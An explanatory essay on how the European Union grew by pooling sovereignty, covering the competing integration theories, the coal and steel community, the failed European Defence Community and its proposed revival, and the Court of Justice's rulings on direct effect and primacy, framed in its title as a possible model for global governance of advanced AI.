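# How the European Union grew by pooling sovereignty, and whether a global body for advanced AI could grow the same way

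## What pooling sovereignty means, and four explanations of why it grows

The European Union (EU) is an association of 27 states that make part of their law together. It grew out of a coal and steel community that six countries founded in the early 1950s, and it now has an elected parliament, a court, a central bank and a currency that most of its members use. States usually guard their independence closely, but an EU law can bind a country whose minister voted against it. The EU has no army to enforce its laws, and any member may leave. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s about why governments agreed to this arrangement and why they kept extending it. In *Planet in Peril* (2022), the historian Michael Bess treats the EU as a precedent for the global control of advanced AI, though one that nobody can simply copy.

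### Terms and institutions

Sovereignty is a state's right to make and enforce final decisions on its own territory. A government can share it by pooling, which means giving up its veto and deciding jointly with other states by a vote that can bind it against its will. It may then lose a vote on something it cares about. A government can also delegate a task or power to an independent body, such as a commission or a court, which may then pursue its own aims.

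*Delegation and pooling in international organizations* (Hooghe and Marks, 2014) shows that some organisations pool a great deal of authority but delegate hardly any, while others do the reverse. The members of the International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, decide by simple majority but give its 300 staff little beyond secretarial work. In the Andean Community, a group of South American states, the secretariat drafts laws and can take a member to court, but every member keeps its veto.

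A decision is supranational when it binds states without needing each state's consent. It is intergovernmental when governments decide and each normally keeps a veto. The rules for a mobile phone sold in the EU come from both kinds of decision. EU law requires new phones to have a USB-C charging socket, and ministers could pass that rule by majority, so no single government could block it. The phone is also subject to value-added tax, and any change to the EU's common rules on that tax needs the agreement of every government.

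The EU can act only in fields where its treaties give it the legal power to do so, called competence. Within those fields, its main institutions work as follows.

- The European Commission, whose members must act independently of their home governments, proposes laws and checks that states apply them.
- The Council of the EU, where national ministers sit, adopts most laws by qualified majority: at least 55% of the states, with at least 65% of the population.
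- The European Parliament, which citizens elect directly, shares the lawmaking with the Council in most fields.
- The European Council, the regular meeting of heads of state or government, sets the general direction and takes on the hardest disputes.
- The Court of Justice interprets EU law and rules on whether states have broken it.
- The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro and supervises their largest banks.

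Ministers overrule one another less often than the voting rules suggest. Moravcsik (2018), in *Preferences, Power and Institutions in 21st-century Europe*, notes that they rarely vote. They look for a consensus and offer compromises or exemptions to a reluctant government, partly because any of their governments may be the reluctant one next time. Moravcsik thinks the formal rules change outcomes very little. Even so, governments signed and ratified treaties that let a majority bind them, and few states elsewhere have gone so far.

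An organisation can grow by admitting more members, taking on more fields, giving up vetoes or acquiring stronger courts. The EU has done all of these, but an organisation can do some without the others. The Andean Community, for example, has a court but has kept its vetoes. A theory that explains one kind of growth well may not help explain another.

### Four explanations

The oldest theory comes from Ernst Haas, a Berkeley political scientist who studied the coal and steel community and published *The Uniting of Europe* in 1958. He called his approach neofunctionalism and defined political integration as a process that leads political actors to "shift their loyalties, expectations and political activities toward a new centre" (quoted in full in Niemann and Schmitter, 2009).

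On this account, governments give a common body one limited task, then find that it cannot do the task properly without some authority over neighbouring fields, a process called spillover. The firms, unions and associations that benefit from the common rules organise at the European level and press for more of them, while officials in the common body draft proposals and broker deals. Ruggie, Katzenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Transformations in World Politics*, stress that governments still set the terms of the first agreement. But governments do not fully control what comes after it, and each step makes going back harder.

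Passport-free travel is a messy example of this mechanism. Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Grand theories of European integration in the twenty-first century*, describe how removing checks at internal borders forced governments to settle which country would handle an asylum claim. They created a common system with weak powers, which could handle only small numbers and broke down when asylum applications reached 1.3 million in 2015. Governments then refused to share out refugees, but they did not abandon open borders, and they strengthened joint monitoring of the outer frontier. Neofunctionalists expect integration to grow unevenly like this, with crises that usually end in more common authority.

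Integration seemed to stall in the 1960s, when the French president Charles de Gaulle halted both the growth of the Commission's powers and the planned move to majority voting. Haas twice declared neofunctionalism obsolescent in the 1970s. Then in the mid-1980s the member states agreed to the Single European Act, a treaty that revived integration, and scholars in Europe returned to Haas's work. Ruggie and colleagues take the revival as a vindication of the theory. The vindication is qualified, because Haas never said how long spillover should take, so almost any stall can be explained as a pause. They also note that the theory does not explain why new members join.

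Haas, the theory's founder, doubted that the process would work outside Europe. In *International Integration* (1961) he asked whether techniques developed in Luxembourg, Paris and Brussels could work in Accra, Bangkok and Cairo, or at the United Nations. He concluded that other regions would follow their own impulses rather than a universal law. He also looked for integration at the global level by coding more than forty years of International Labour Organization conventions. Ruggie and colleagues report that he found few of the effects he had predicted, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to repeat the European experience worldwide.

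De Gaulle poses less of a problem for liberal intergovernmentalism, the rival theory of Andrew Moravcsik of Princeton. De Gaulle disliked supranational institutions, yet in the early 1960s he accepted a common European farm policy that came with them. Moravcsik argues that de Gaulle put economic interest ahead of conviction because French farmers were producing surpluses, further subsidies from Paris would have overburdened the budget, and the common policy opened a protected market in Germany.

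Moravcsik breaks each major decision into three stages. First, governments form preferences under pressure from groups at home, mainly producers, and within limits set by budgets and other public concerns. Next, they bargain with one another. Finally, they design institutions to hold everyone to the deal.

At the bargaining stage, the government that needs an agreement least has the advantage. Moravcsik uses a model from the mathematician John Nash, in which the parties divide a gain to maximise the product of what each receives above what it would have with no deal. Suppose two states can share a gain worth 10, and that without a deal the first would have 4 and the second nothing. If *x* is the first state's share, (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*) is largest when *x* is 7, which leaves 3 for the second.

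Governments that have struck a deal still give up their vetoes because the promises in it are easy to break. A government that opens its market this year may want to shelter a favoured industry next year, and it knows the others will be tempted too. Majority votes, independent officials and courts make the promises believable. Moravcsik therefore expects some of the deepest institutions in sensitive fields such as farming and money, where both the gains and the temptation to cheat are large. Looser coordination is enough where states only need a common standard.

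*Was Anybody Ever a Liberal Intergovernmentalist?* (Jupille and Parsons, 2022) describes this theory as the usual reference point for three decades of research. Moravcsik tested it on five major episodes up to 1992 and found that economic interests explained them better than geopolitics, federal ideals or the initiative of officials. He concedes that the Commission may have made a real difference in the negotiations for the Single European Act, and that economic interests alone might well have produced an elaborate free trade area instead of the EU.

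Sebastian Rosato, a political scientist at Notre Dame, would offer fear as the missing explanation. Rosato (2011), in *Europe's Troubles*, attributes the building of the European Community, the EU's forerunner, to the overwhelming power of the Soviet Union. His International Security policy brief of the same year, *A Bleak Future for the European Project*, gives the reasoning. Neither France nor West Germany could counter Soviet power alone, and both worried that American troops might one day go home. Military strength rested on economic strength, so they built a single regional economy. Scholars of international relations call this a realist account, meaning that it holds that states care first about survival and surrender sovereignty only when survival is at stake.

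By this logic, the Soviet collapse in 1991 removed the reason for union. Rosato forecast that the Europeans would build no political or military union and that the economic one would at best muddle along, with states perhaps taking back control of trade and money. Fifteen years later the forecast looks half right. There is no European army, and governments still decide the main questions of foreign and defence policy by unanimity. But no country has given up the euro, and four more have adopted it. The euro's timing also fits the theory poorly, because governments agreed the treaty that created it in the same month the Soviet Union dissolved. Rosato answers that talks on a single currency began in the late 1980s and modified an existing system.

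If a common enemy drives integration, a new threat should revive it. Hansen finds that the EU's strategy documents emphasized trade and the spread of democracy in 2003, but threats and "strategic autonomy" by 2016. This shift fits Rosato's argument, but changing the wording of a strategy is much easier for states than handing over command of their armies.

Voters hardly appear in Rosato's account, and in Moravcsik's they matter mainly when a concrete policy hurts them. Hooghe and Marks put voters at the centre of postfunctionalism, the theory they introduced in *A Postfunctionalist Theory of European Integration* (2009). The paper's subtitle describes a shift from "permissive consensus" to "constraining dissensus". For decades most citizens left decisions about European integration to officials and party leaders, but on this view they have not done so since about 1991.

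Hooghe and Marks accept that interdependence creates a practical case for joint rules, but they think the outcome depends on where people argue about it. Ministers and interest groups in a closed room will mostly argue over costs and benefits. An election or a referendum lets parties appeal to national identity, and people with a strong and exclusive attachment to their own nation may reject a common solution that would leave them better off. The other theories can explain deadlock fairly easily, but Hooghe and Marks also expect that integration can go into reverse.

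Moravcsik objects that symbolic opposition wins only symbolic concessions. His example is Ireland's first referendum on the Lisbon Treaty, in 2008. Four-fifths of those who voted No gave a deciding reason that was false or unrelated to Europe, or could give no reason at all, and a second vote reversed the result. His point about Ireland is fair, but Britain is harder for his argument to explain. He called Brexit "illusory" in 2016, and other intergovernmentalists expected Britain to leave the EU in name while staying in the single market, but it left both the EU and the single market. Identity politics is also not peculiar to Europe, and Hooghe and Marks (2019), in *Is liberal intergovernmentalism regressive*, see little sense in confining their theory to Europe.

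Hooghe and Marks apply three of the theories to the debt crisis that struck the euro countries from 2010. In the intergovernmentalist account, northern creditors, who had less to lose, set the terms for Greece and other debtors and did just enough to prevent a break-up. In the neofunctionalist account, governments had launched a currency with no shared budget to absorb shocks, and because it had become too costly to abandon, they agreed to measures they had earlier refused. A postfunctionalist emphasizes that governments, fearing the rising nationalist parties, ruled out a common budget and passed much of the work to the ECB and to regulators. Rosato, writing during the crisis, took the quarrels between France and Germany as a sign that the union was fraying.

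The crisis ended with a stronger ECB and joint supervision of banks, which is hard to reconcile with fraying. Choosing among the other explanations is harder, and Hooghe and Marks regard them as complementary. Moravcsik argues that the rival theories can't predict anything without his account of interests and bargaining. He is persuasive on who set the terms in this crisis. But the creditors' bargaining power does not explain why abandoning the euro had become so expensive. Explaining that requires the history of earlier steps that Haas's followers supply.

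### Five questions for every case

No single case will settle a dispute of this kind. Asking the same questions of each one at least makes the cases comparable.

1. What did states gain that they could not get alone? Haas and Moravcsik both start here. The kind of gain matters as well as its size, because a benefit that members can keep by cheating calls for stronger institutions than a common technical standard does.

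2. What did staying out cost? In the Nash example a good fallback was worth more than half the prize. During the refugee crisis the states far from the main routes could refuse to take people in and suffer little for it, and no common scheme survived their refusal.

3. Did one state dominate? A very strong member can pay for an organisation and push it forward. It is also likely to need the organisation least, and its partners may fear that common rules will turn out to be its rules. Dominance from outside can work the other way and drive weaker states together, as Rosato thinks Soviet power did.

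4. Who could enforce? The answer may be a court, an independent commission, the other members, or nobody. Moravcsik's argument about believable promises depends on it.

5. How alike were the members? Schimmelfennig and Winzen (2019), in *Grand Theories, Differentiated Integration*, studied EU treaty making from 1992 to 2016 and found that differences in wealth and in national identity both made it likelier that some states would stay outside a common policy while the rest went ahead. The same happened when integration reached the core powers of the state. Unlike members can evidently still build something together, though they may not all end up bound by the same rules.

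## Coal and steel accepted, a European army refused, 1950–1954

The first European body with binding powers over its members grew out of French anxiety about German industry. The mines and mills of the Ruhr valley had armed Germany in two world wars, and after 1945 the occupying powers controlled them, from 1949 through the International Ruhr Authority. However, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community* (Alter and Steinberg, 2007) explains that by 1949 it was clear the United States meant to restore a sovereign West Germany largely free of outside supervision. France could object to this but not prevent it.

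The worry was about coal as well as weapons. French steelmakers needed German coking coal, the kind used in blast furnaces, and governments expected both coal and steel to stay scarce. If Germany fully controlled the Ruhr, it could supply its own mills first and leave its neighbours short while they were still rebuilding.

Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, had also pressed the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, to propose a policy for Germany, and the two were due to meet their British colleague in London in May 1950. Jean Monnet, who ran France's economic planning office, suggested that France and Germany place all their coal and steel under a common High Authority, in an arrangement other European countries could join. Monnet's staff worked in the "utmost secrecy", according to CVCE's *The declaration of 9 May 1950*, and Schuman still had to win over his own government.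 He announced the plan on 9 May, after the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, had sent his agreement.

Adenauer had good reason to agree quickly. The Ruhr Authority supervised Germany alone, while the High Authority would supervise French mills on the same terms as German ones. West Germany would get an equal seat in return for giving up control over its heavy industry that it did not yet have. The Allies wound up the Ruhr Authority once the new Community was in place. France was about to lose its existing control over German industry, and accepted weaker control that might last.

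### Britain stays out

Britain could have been a founder, but in early June 1950 Clement Attlee's Labour government refused France's condition that every participating government accept the principle of a binding High Authority before the talks began. Labour had nationalised the coal mines three years before and was about to nationalise steel, so it was reluctant to give up control of either. Attlee told the House of Commons that the country could not hand its most vital economic forces to an undemocratic body that answered to nobody.

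Refusing also did Britain little harm at the time. It had the largest coal industry in western Europe, did not depend on the Ruhr, and did much of its trade with the Commonwealth. Britain had reassessed its interests by 1961, when it first applied to join the Community's successor.

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg opened negotiations in Paris on 20 June 1950. They signed the Treaty of Paris on 18 April 1951, and it entered into force on 23 July 1952 for a term of fifty years.

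### The High Authority's powers

Monnet had hoped for a planning body that could run the coal and steel industries as a whole, but the negotiators wanted resources to rebuild their own countries' industries. French producers fought for favourable access to German coal, and Belgian, Dutch and Italian firms asked for subsidies and time to adjust. The talks still gave the High Authority powers that few international bodies have had before or since. Its nine members served for six years, decided by majority and could take no instructions from any government.

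- **Prices.** Firms had to publish their prices and could not charge one customer more than another. Railways had to carry every firm's steel at the same rates, whatever its nationality.
- **Cartels.** Agreements between firms to fix prices or share out markets were generally illegal, and mergers needed the High Authority's approval.
- **Levies.** The High Authority taxed coal and steel output directly, at up to 1% of its value, and needed the governments' consent only to go higher.
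- **Investment.** It could lend to firms, and it could block investments that relied on illegal subsidies.
- **Crises.** If the governments agreed that there was a "manifest crisis", it could set production quotas.

It could also fine firms that broke the rules and withhold payments.

The Dutch did not trust a High Authority with so much independence and insisted on a Council of Ministers to control it. Important measures needed the Council's assent. A Court of Justice heard complaints from governments and firms, and an assembly of national parliamentarians could dismiss the High Authority. Pierre Pescatore, who later sat on that court, observes in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification* (2002) that the treaty drew little attention to its supranational character, using the word "supranational" in only one article, where it describes the duties of the High Authority's members.

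### The Community in practice

The common market for coal, iron ore and scrap opened in February 1953, when the six agreed to abolish their tariffs and quotas on these goods. No tariffs or quotas were protecting these markets at the time, so Alter and Steinberg call the vote mainly symbolic. The real barriers were national policies, which remained in place. The French government kept controlling domestic steel prices, in breach of the treaty, and made up for it with cheap loans. Germany delayed breaking up its industrial combines and had abandoned the effort by 1958. Italy had won five years of protection and kept its exceptions after they should have ended. Its steel output roughly tripled between 1951 and 1961.

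The rule on published prices also failed. In 1954 the High Authority admitted that most firms ignored it. Unable to stop them, it allowed prices to differ from the published list by up to 2.5%, a concession known as the Monnet Margin. French and Italian steelmakers sued, and the Court ruled the margin illegal. Alter and Steinberg slightly overstate the case when they remark that only the High Authority itself was truly held to the rules. Their own footnotes describe a Dutch coal association that challenged a German bonus for miners in 1956. The Court ruled against the bonus in 1961, and Germany repealed it in 1964, after years of prodding.

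The largest test came in 1958–59, when Europe had more coal than it could sell. The High Authority asked the Council to declare a manifest crisis, which would have given the Authority control over production. Belgium, Luxembourg and the Netherlands were in favour, but Germany, France and Italy refused in May 1959. They agreed to some aid for Belgium and otherwise held that each government should deal with its own mines. The refusal came soon after Haas published *The Uniting of Europe*.

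Alter and Steinberg call the Community "mainly a paper tiger" and give three reasons. The scarcity it was meant to manage never arrived, because freight became cheaper and American coking coal became plentiful. It had no power over the policies that distorted trade most, such as exchange rates and cheap state loans. Finally, no government much wanted competition in steel, and each was content to protect its own producers as long as the others did the same.

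The Commission, which had absorbed the High Authority, used the emergency powers once, in 1981. World demand for steel had slumped in 1974, and governments had spent years and a great deal of money failing to fix the problem separately. They then let the Commission impose quotas on about 80% of steel products. Alter and Steinberg think governments were willing to do this partly because the treaty would lapse in 2002, so the powers could not become permanent. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, governments refused to let the Commission impose quotas again.

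All this counts against the claim that the Community worked as its founders planned. Haas saw more coal and steel crossing borders, and firms and unions organising at the European level, and concluded that "political integration is taking place". Later historians found little sign that the Community had caused the increase in trade. By the 1980s industry associations bargained in Brussels much as Haas had predicted, but they did not press for more integration when the crisis passed. Alter and Steinberg found no constituency for integration itself, only constituencies for or against particular policies.

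In these years the six seem to have behaved more as the British historian Alan Milward described. He held that governments built the Community to rescue their own nation-states. Gillingham, in *A Theoretical Vacuum*, calls that thesis "fanciful" and says little evidence of such a grand design has turned up. He may well be right about the design, but in coal and steel governments did take what helped them rebuild national industries and left the rest of the treaty unused.

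The case for the Community as a political settlement is stronger. Gillingham himself, in an earlier book quoted by Alter and Steinberg, judged its economic impact slight but credited the Schuman Plan with ending the contest for control of heavy industry that had wrecked earlier attempts to reorganise Europe. This is hard to test, because Germany might have behaved the same way without the Plan. But France could not know that in 1950, and a guarantee could be worth having even if France never needed to use it.

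The institutions also outlasted the policies. Pescatore recalls that the negotiators of the European Economic Community (EEC), the general common market of 1958, used the coal and steel treaty as their working model because it was in force and had trained the people who would write the next one. They kept its Council, Court, assembly and independent executive but not all of its powers, although the new Community covered a much wider field. They rejected a clause that would have made the new Commission responsible for seeing that the Community's aims were achieved, as the High Authority had been, and they left out the power to withhold payments from states that disobeyed. Alter and Steinberg suggest that the first Community's weakness may even have helped, since governments had seen that they could keep such a body under control.

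### A treaty for one army

North Korea invaded the South five days after the coal and steel talks began. The United States feared a similar attack in Europe and soon called for German troops to help defend it, five years after the end of the war. France wanted German soldiers without a German army. In October 1950 its prime minister, René Pleven, therefore proposed another plan written by Monnet, for a European army that would include German soldiers.

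The six signed the treaty for a European Defence Community on 27 May 1952. Its 132 articles, which Fabbrini (2024) goes through in *European Defense Integration after Trump's Re-Election*, barred members from recruiting or keeping national armed forces in Europe, apart from police and a head of state's guard. Members could keep troops for service overseas, an exception that mattered mostly to France and its colonies. All other troops would wear a common uniform, and existing units would pass to the Community as soon as the treaty took effect.

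A Commissariat of nine, modelled on the High Authority, would train and station the troops, place arms orders and license every factory that made war materiel. The Council would normally decide by simple majority. If the six split evenly, the side whose members supplied at least two-thirds of the contributions would win. The Council would have to approve the total budget unanimously but could divide it up by a two-thirds vote. In wartime the forces would come under the supreme commander of NATO, the Atlantic alliance that the United States and eleven other countries had founded in 1949. The treaty also required the Community's assembly to draft plans for a federal or confederal Europe, which led to a project for a European Political Community.

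The end of the occupation and West Germany's return to sovereignty depended on the army treaty. The Western Allies had set this condition in an agreement with Bonn, signed the day before the treaty, as the EU lawyer Robert Schütze recounts in Verfassungsblog's *On Reviving the 1952 European Defence Community* (2026). West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg ratified the treaty in 1953 and 1954. Italy had no objection in principle but held back, hoping to trade its consent for the disputed city of Trieste.

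In France, which had proposed the army, one government after another put off the vote. The French government asked for late changes, and the four states that had ratified the treaty answered with a counterproposal. On 30 August 1954 the National Assembly voted by 319 to 264 to postpone the debate indefinitely. It never voted on the treaty itself, but everyone understood that the postponement ended the plan for an army, and the plan for a Political Community ended with it.

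### Why steel and not soldiers

Finabel (2026) attributes the refusal partly to the growing strength of Gaullists and communists in the Assembly. The Gaullists would not give up the French army, and the communists opposed an alliance against Moscow. The paper also cites Britain's lack of interest, which left France afraid of being locked into an organisation dominated by Germany. Hostility to NATO's wartime command also played some part. These were all factors in the vote, but Britain's absence and Germany's size had not stopped the Assembly from ratifying the coal and steel treaty less than three years earlier.

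One difference between the two treaties was what France had to give up. Under the coal and steel treaty, France accepted limits on its own industry and gained some control over West Germany's larger one. The army treaty would have required France to merge its existing army with a German one that did not yet exist. West Germany would have given up almost nothing, as with coal, and again stood to gain equality, while France would have given up far more.

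A government could also go back on its coal and steel promises more easily than it could have gone back on a promise to share an army. The six ignored many coal and steel rules within months, which they could do because the mines, budgets and police stayed in national hands. A state that had handed over its troops would have been much less able to defy a decision it disliked. This helps explain why the High Authority, being weak, was acceptable to its members and a similar body with soldiers was not.

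Refusal was also easier for France in 1954 because it had a good alternative, though not yet a written one, whereas in 1950 it had no good alternative to the Schuman Plan. By October 1954 the Western governments had agreed to let West Germany join NATO with its own army, inside a looser pact called the Western European Union that included Britain. The agreements were in force by May 1955, and Schütze notes that parliaments approved them by larger majorities than the Defence Community had received. After refusing the common army, France ended up with the separate German army it had been trying to avoid. It evidently found German soldiers under NATO easier to accept than the loss of its own army, though British membership and limits on German weapons also made the new arrangement more attractive.

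The refusal of a European army fits poorly with Rosato's theory that fear drives union. The Soviet threat was large in 1954, so by his theory the six should have pooled their armies before anything else. A defender of the theory can reply that the American guarantee let Europeans feel safe without a merger, and that tensions had eased after Stalin's death and the Korean armistice in 1953. But then fear explains a union only where no outside protector is available.

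The French quarrel also looks much like the identity politics that Hooghe and Marks describe, with deputies across the parties defending the nation's army against a scheme ministers had agreed among themselves. The easy public consent they see in the early decades may never have existed on matters as close to the nation as its army. Governments also turned down a transport community in these years, so the success of coal and steel did not make the next sector easy, even where no army or national symbol was involved.

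### The attempt to revive the treaty

American protection may have made it safe to refuse the Defence Community, and doubts about that protection have revived the idea. After Donald Trump's re-election in November 2024, Federico Fabbrini, a professor of EU law in Dublin, argued that the 1952 treaty is still open for ratification. Four of the six signatories ratified it and never withdrew, so only Italy and France would still have to ratify it, whereas changing the EU treaties requires all 27 members to agree. *Getting Serious about European Defence Integration* (Fabbrini, Goulard and colleagues, 2025) discusses the precedent at greater length as part of ALCIDE, a project Fabbrini founded.

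*Reviving the 1952 European Defense Community* (Fabbrini 2026) contrasts the treaty with the EU's present rearmament plan, which relies on national budgets and €150 billion in loans that states must repay. Fabbrini expects the plan to favour countries that can borrow cheaply and to leave Europe with many separate armies. He also cites a 2024 survey in which 77% of Europeans favoured a common defence and security policy. But people can want a common policy without wanting to abolish their own country's army, which the treaty would do.

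Schütze thinks the treaty has been legally dead since 1954. Under international law, a later agreement on the same subject ends an earlier one if the parties meant it to, and he thinks the agreement that created the Western European Union did this. In Verfassungsblog's *Why the European Defence Community Can Be Revived* (2026), Fabbrini and Franz Mayer answer that European governments abandon treaties explicitly when they want to, as they did with the failed EU constitution in 2007. They never did so with this treaty. Schütze also objects that a treaty with a fifty-year term would have expired in 2004. That argument is weak because the fifty years start when the treaty enters into force, which has not happened.

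His point about Germany is harder to answer. He argues that the German constitutional court's 2009 ruling on the Lisbon Treaty bars Germany from joining such an army, so it would have to withdraw its old ratification as soon as the treaty took effect. In Verfassungsblog's *Reviving the EDC Treaty is Legally Feasible* (2026), Fabbrini, Mayer and Niels Kirst reply that a state cannot normally use its own constitution to escape an international obligation. They may be right about the law, but the plan would still need Germany to be willing to take part.

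The politics are harder than the law, as Fabbrini admits. France now has nuclear weapons, which it did not in 1954, and its president alone decides whether to use them. The Gaullist right and much of the left still dislike placing French troops under a NATO commander, who has always been an American. Fabbrini and his co-authors suggest appointing a French general. The treaty would also start with the original six members, leaving out Poland and the Baltic states, which feel most threatened by Russia, until they applied and were admitted.

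The proposal has got furthest in Italy. Mauro Del Barba, a centrist deputy, introduced a ratification bill on 3 April 2025, and senators have since followed. Manfred Weber, who leads Europe's main centre-right party, took up the idea in September 2026 as an answer to outside threats and political fears at home, according to Adnkronos' *Weber rispolvera la “Ced”* (2026). In an interview with Lanzavecchia (2026), *Ue, Picierno (Sp): "Su difesa riparta da De Gasperi"*, Pina Picierno, a vice-president of the European Parliament, urged the Italian government to relaunch the project.

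By early December 2026 neither Italy nor France had ratified the treaty. Fabbrini found Giorgia Meloni's government silent on the bill, but the government has opposed a much smaller step. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reported that on 1 December the Italian Chamber, on the government's advice, rejected opposition motions to move beyond national vetoes in the EU. A majority that wants to keep Italy's veto is unlikely to vote soon for a treaty that would dissolve the Italian army.

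## How the Court of Justice gained authority over national law

The coal and steel community had a Court of Justice, but a government that lost a case there could delay complying. Germany kept its miners' bonus for three years after the Court ruled against it. When the same six countries set up the European Economic Community in 1958, they gave the Court hardly any more power to make governments comply. The Commission or another member could sue a state that broke the treaty, and the Court could declare the breach, but it could not impose fines until the 1990s.

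The new treaty also opened a less obvious route through the member states' courts. Its Article 177, now Article 267 of the EU's main working treaty, let national judges ask the Court in Luxembourg questions during an ordinary lawsuit. The International Court of Justice, by comparison, hears disputes only between states.

### The preliminary reference

Lawyers call this procedure a preliminary reference. EUR-Lex's *Precedence of European law* defines a preliminary ruling as the Court's reply to a national court's question about what EU law means or whether an EU act is valid. It works like this:

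1. Someone in a national case, say a firm disputing a tax bill, argues that EU law is on its side.
2. The judge, unsure what the EU rule means, suspends the case and sends the Court a question. Any court may ask. A court whose decisions nobody can appeal normally must.
3. The parties, the Commission and the member governments can send the Court their views.
4. The Court interprets the rule. It does not establish the facts or strike down the national law.
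5. The national judge takes up the case again and has to apply the Court's answer in deciding it.

The process ends in a national judgment with the same force as any other. A government can ignore an international court and suffer little more than embarrassment, but to ignore this judgment it would have to defy its own judges, whose orders its tax offices and bailiffs carry out every day.

Karen Alter argues that the negotiators designed the procedure to help national courts interpret the treaty uniformly and to let people question the Community's own acts, not to challenge national laws. Using it against national laws required two further rules. Private parties had to be able to rely on the treaty before a national judge, and the treaty had to override any national law that contradicted it. The treaty contained no general rule on either point, so the Court established both.

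### Van Gend en Loos and direct effect

In September 1960 the Dutch transport firm Van Gend en Loos imported ureaformaldehyde, a resin used in glue, from West Germany. Dutch customs charged a duty of 8%. Article 12 of the treaty forbade members to raise the duties they charged one another. The firm argued that the duty had been 3% when the treaty took effect in January 1958. A new tariff had since moved the resin into a category with a higher duty. The Dutch authorities replied that the resin had always counted as glue, which had carried a duty of 10%, so the duty had fallen.

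A tax tribunal in Amsterdam asked the Court whether a firm could rely on Article 12. According to the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court, Van Gend & Loos, Case 26-62* (1963), the Dutch, Belgian and German governments all said no. Belgium argued that this was a question of Dutch constitutional law and outside the Court's jurisdiction. Germany argued that a customs duty contrary to Article 12 would still be valid in German law. The Dutch government warned that letting firms rely on the article might make states less willing to cooperate in future. Even the Court's legal adviser, the advocate-general, recommended answering that Article 12 bound only states.

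The judges disagreed. The treaty's purpose was to create a common market, which directly concerns the people who trade in it, so they reasoned that the treaty had to be more than a set of promises between governments. Its preamble referred to peoples as well as governments, and it created institutions whose powers affected citizens. The judges also took Article 177 as a sign that the states expected people to invoke Community law before national courts. The Court concluded that the states had limited their sovereign rights, "albeit within limited fields", and that their citizens also had rights under the new legal order.

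The Court then turned to the wording of Article 12, which was a clear prohibition with no conditions attached. No parliament had to pass anything before a judge could apply it, so the firm could rely on it in a Dutch court. The rule that people and firms can rely on EU law in national courts is called direct effect. It covers only provisions precise enough for a judge to apply as they stand.

The Court also had a practical concern that if only the Commission and other governments could act against a breach, they might act too late. Importers had a strong incentive to check their own customs bills, and the judges described this vigilance as an additional form of supervision.

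The argument from purpose is open to doubt, since half of the treaty's signatories had just denied that they intended any such thing. The argument from Article 177 is better but not conclusive. The treaty already made one kind of Community law, the regulation, directly applicable in every state, so national judges would have had questions to refer to the Court anyway. The Court left the tribunal in Amsterdam to decide whether the old duty had been 3% or 10%.

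### Costa v ENEL and primacy

Direct effect would not have lasted long if a parliament could cancel it with a new law. A dispute over an electricity bill raised this question the next year. Italy had nationalised its electricity industry in December 1962 and handed it to a state board, ENEL. Flaminio Costa, a shareholder in one of the companies affected, contested an ENEL bill before a minor court in Milan and argued that the nationalisation broke four articles of the treaty. The Italian constitutional court had recently taken the ordinary view that a later statute prevails over an earlier one, even if the earlier one had brought a treaty into Italian law.

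The Italian government called the Milan judge's reference "absolutely inadmissible", arguing that an Italian judge had to apply Italian law. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Costa v ENEL, Case 6/64* (1964), the European Court of Justice reasoned mostly from what would follow if that were true. A state's treaty obligations would last only until its parliament passed a conflicting law. The treaty's procedures for requesting an exemption would be pointless, since a state could exempt itself by passing an ordinary law. Community law would also come to differ between countries, a danger that the European Parliament's research service highlights in its account of the case (EPRS, 2024). The Court held that a later national law could not override the treaty. The rule that EU law prevails over conflicting national law is called primacy.

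The chapter *Costa and the Primacy of Union Law* points out that the original treaties did not contain the rule of primacy and that the present ones still do not. The closest governments have come to adding it is a declaration attached to the Lisbon Treaty that recalls the Court's case law. The judges argued convincingly that the Community needed primacy to work, but less convincingly that the six member states had already agreed to it.

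Costa himself gained very little. Two of the four articles gave him no rights, and a third only required Italy to treat foreigners no worse than Italians. The Court left the Milan judge to decide whether ENEL was the kind of monopoly the fourth article prohibited. Italy kept its electricity board even though it lost the argument about principle.

### Why governments put up with it

Governments had fought both rulings in court, yet they did not seriously try to reverse them by changing the treaty, partly because the stakes were small. Alter argues that politicians judge a ruling by its immediate effects on them, while judges care about the doctrine it establishes. By the time later cases gave the doctrine serious consequences for governments, reversing it required every government to agree and every country to ratify the change.

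Joseph Weiler, a legal scholar, proposed a more political explanation in 1991. He argued that governments could accept being tightly bound by Community law because none of them had to accept a new law it disliked. De Gaulle withdrew French ministers from the Council in 1965. The compromise that brought them back in January 1966 let any government, in practice, block a vote by claiming that very important interests were at stake. As the Leiden law professor Schermers summarises Weiler's argument, the legal structure became more federal while the political structure moved back towards a loose confederation.

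Both judgments came before the compromise, but this is less of a problem for Weiler's bargain than it seems, because the treaty still required unanimity for many important decisions in those years. However, a veto over new laws did not protect governments from surprising interpretations of old ones. Weiler's bargain also doesn't explain the Single European Act of 1986, in which governments gave up many vetoes even though they knew by then how binding the resulting laws would be.

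The political scientist Geoffrey Garrett thinks governments kept the Court because it served their interests. As in Moravcsik's theory, they wanted open markets and needed someone to identify governments that broke the rules. On this view, the judges also avoided offending the most powerful members. Garrett's best-known example is Cassis de Dijon, a 1979 case in which Germany lost the right to keep out a French liqueur but, as a major exporter, benefited from the principle behind the ruling.

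This is difficult to test because a cautious court would avoid the clashes that might show its caution. Clifford Carrubba, Matthew Gabel and Charles Hankla examined rulings from 1987 to 1997 and found that the Court sided with a government more often when other governments had submitted views in its support. Alec Stone Sweet and Thomas Brunell reanalyzed the same evidence and found little sign that the threat of being overridden or disobeyed explained this pattern. The Court may simply have been persuaded by good legal arguments in the submissions.

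Governments did sometimes resist the Court's rulings. In 1990 the Court required employers' pension schemes to treat men and women equally, which could have cost billions. The member states added a protocol to the Maastricht Treaty that kept the principle of equal treatment but limited the ruling to pension rights earned after the date of the judgment.

Other explanations focus on actors below the level of governments. Burley and Mattli (1993), in *Europe before the Court*, revived Haas's neofunctionalism to explain the Court's rise. A firm can sue to recover a customs duty without caring about European unity. Its lawyers gain a new line of business, and national judges gain the power to set aside acts of parliament, which many of them had never been able to question. The Court encouraged all of them, and because it presented each step as a technical matter of law, politicians found it awkward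 to object.

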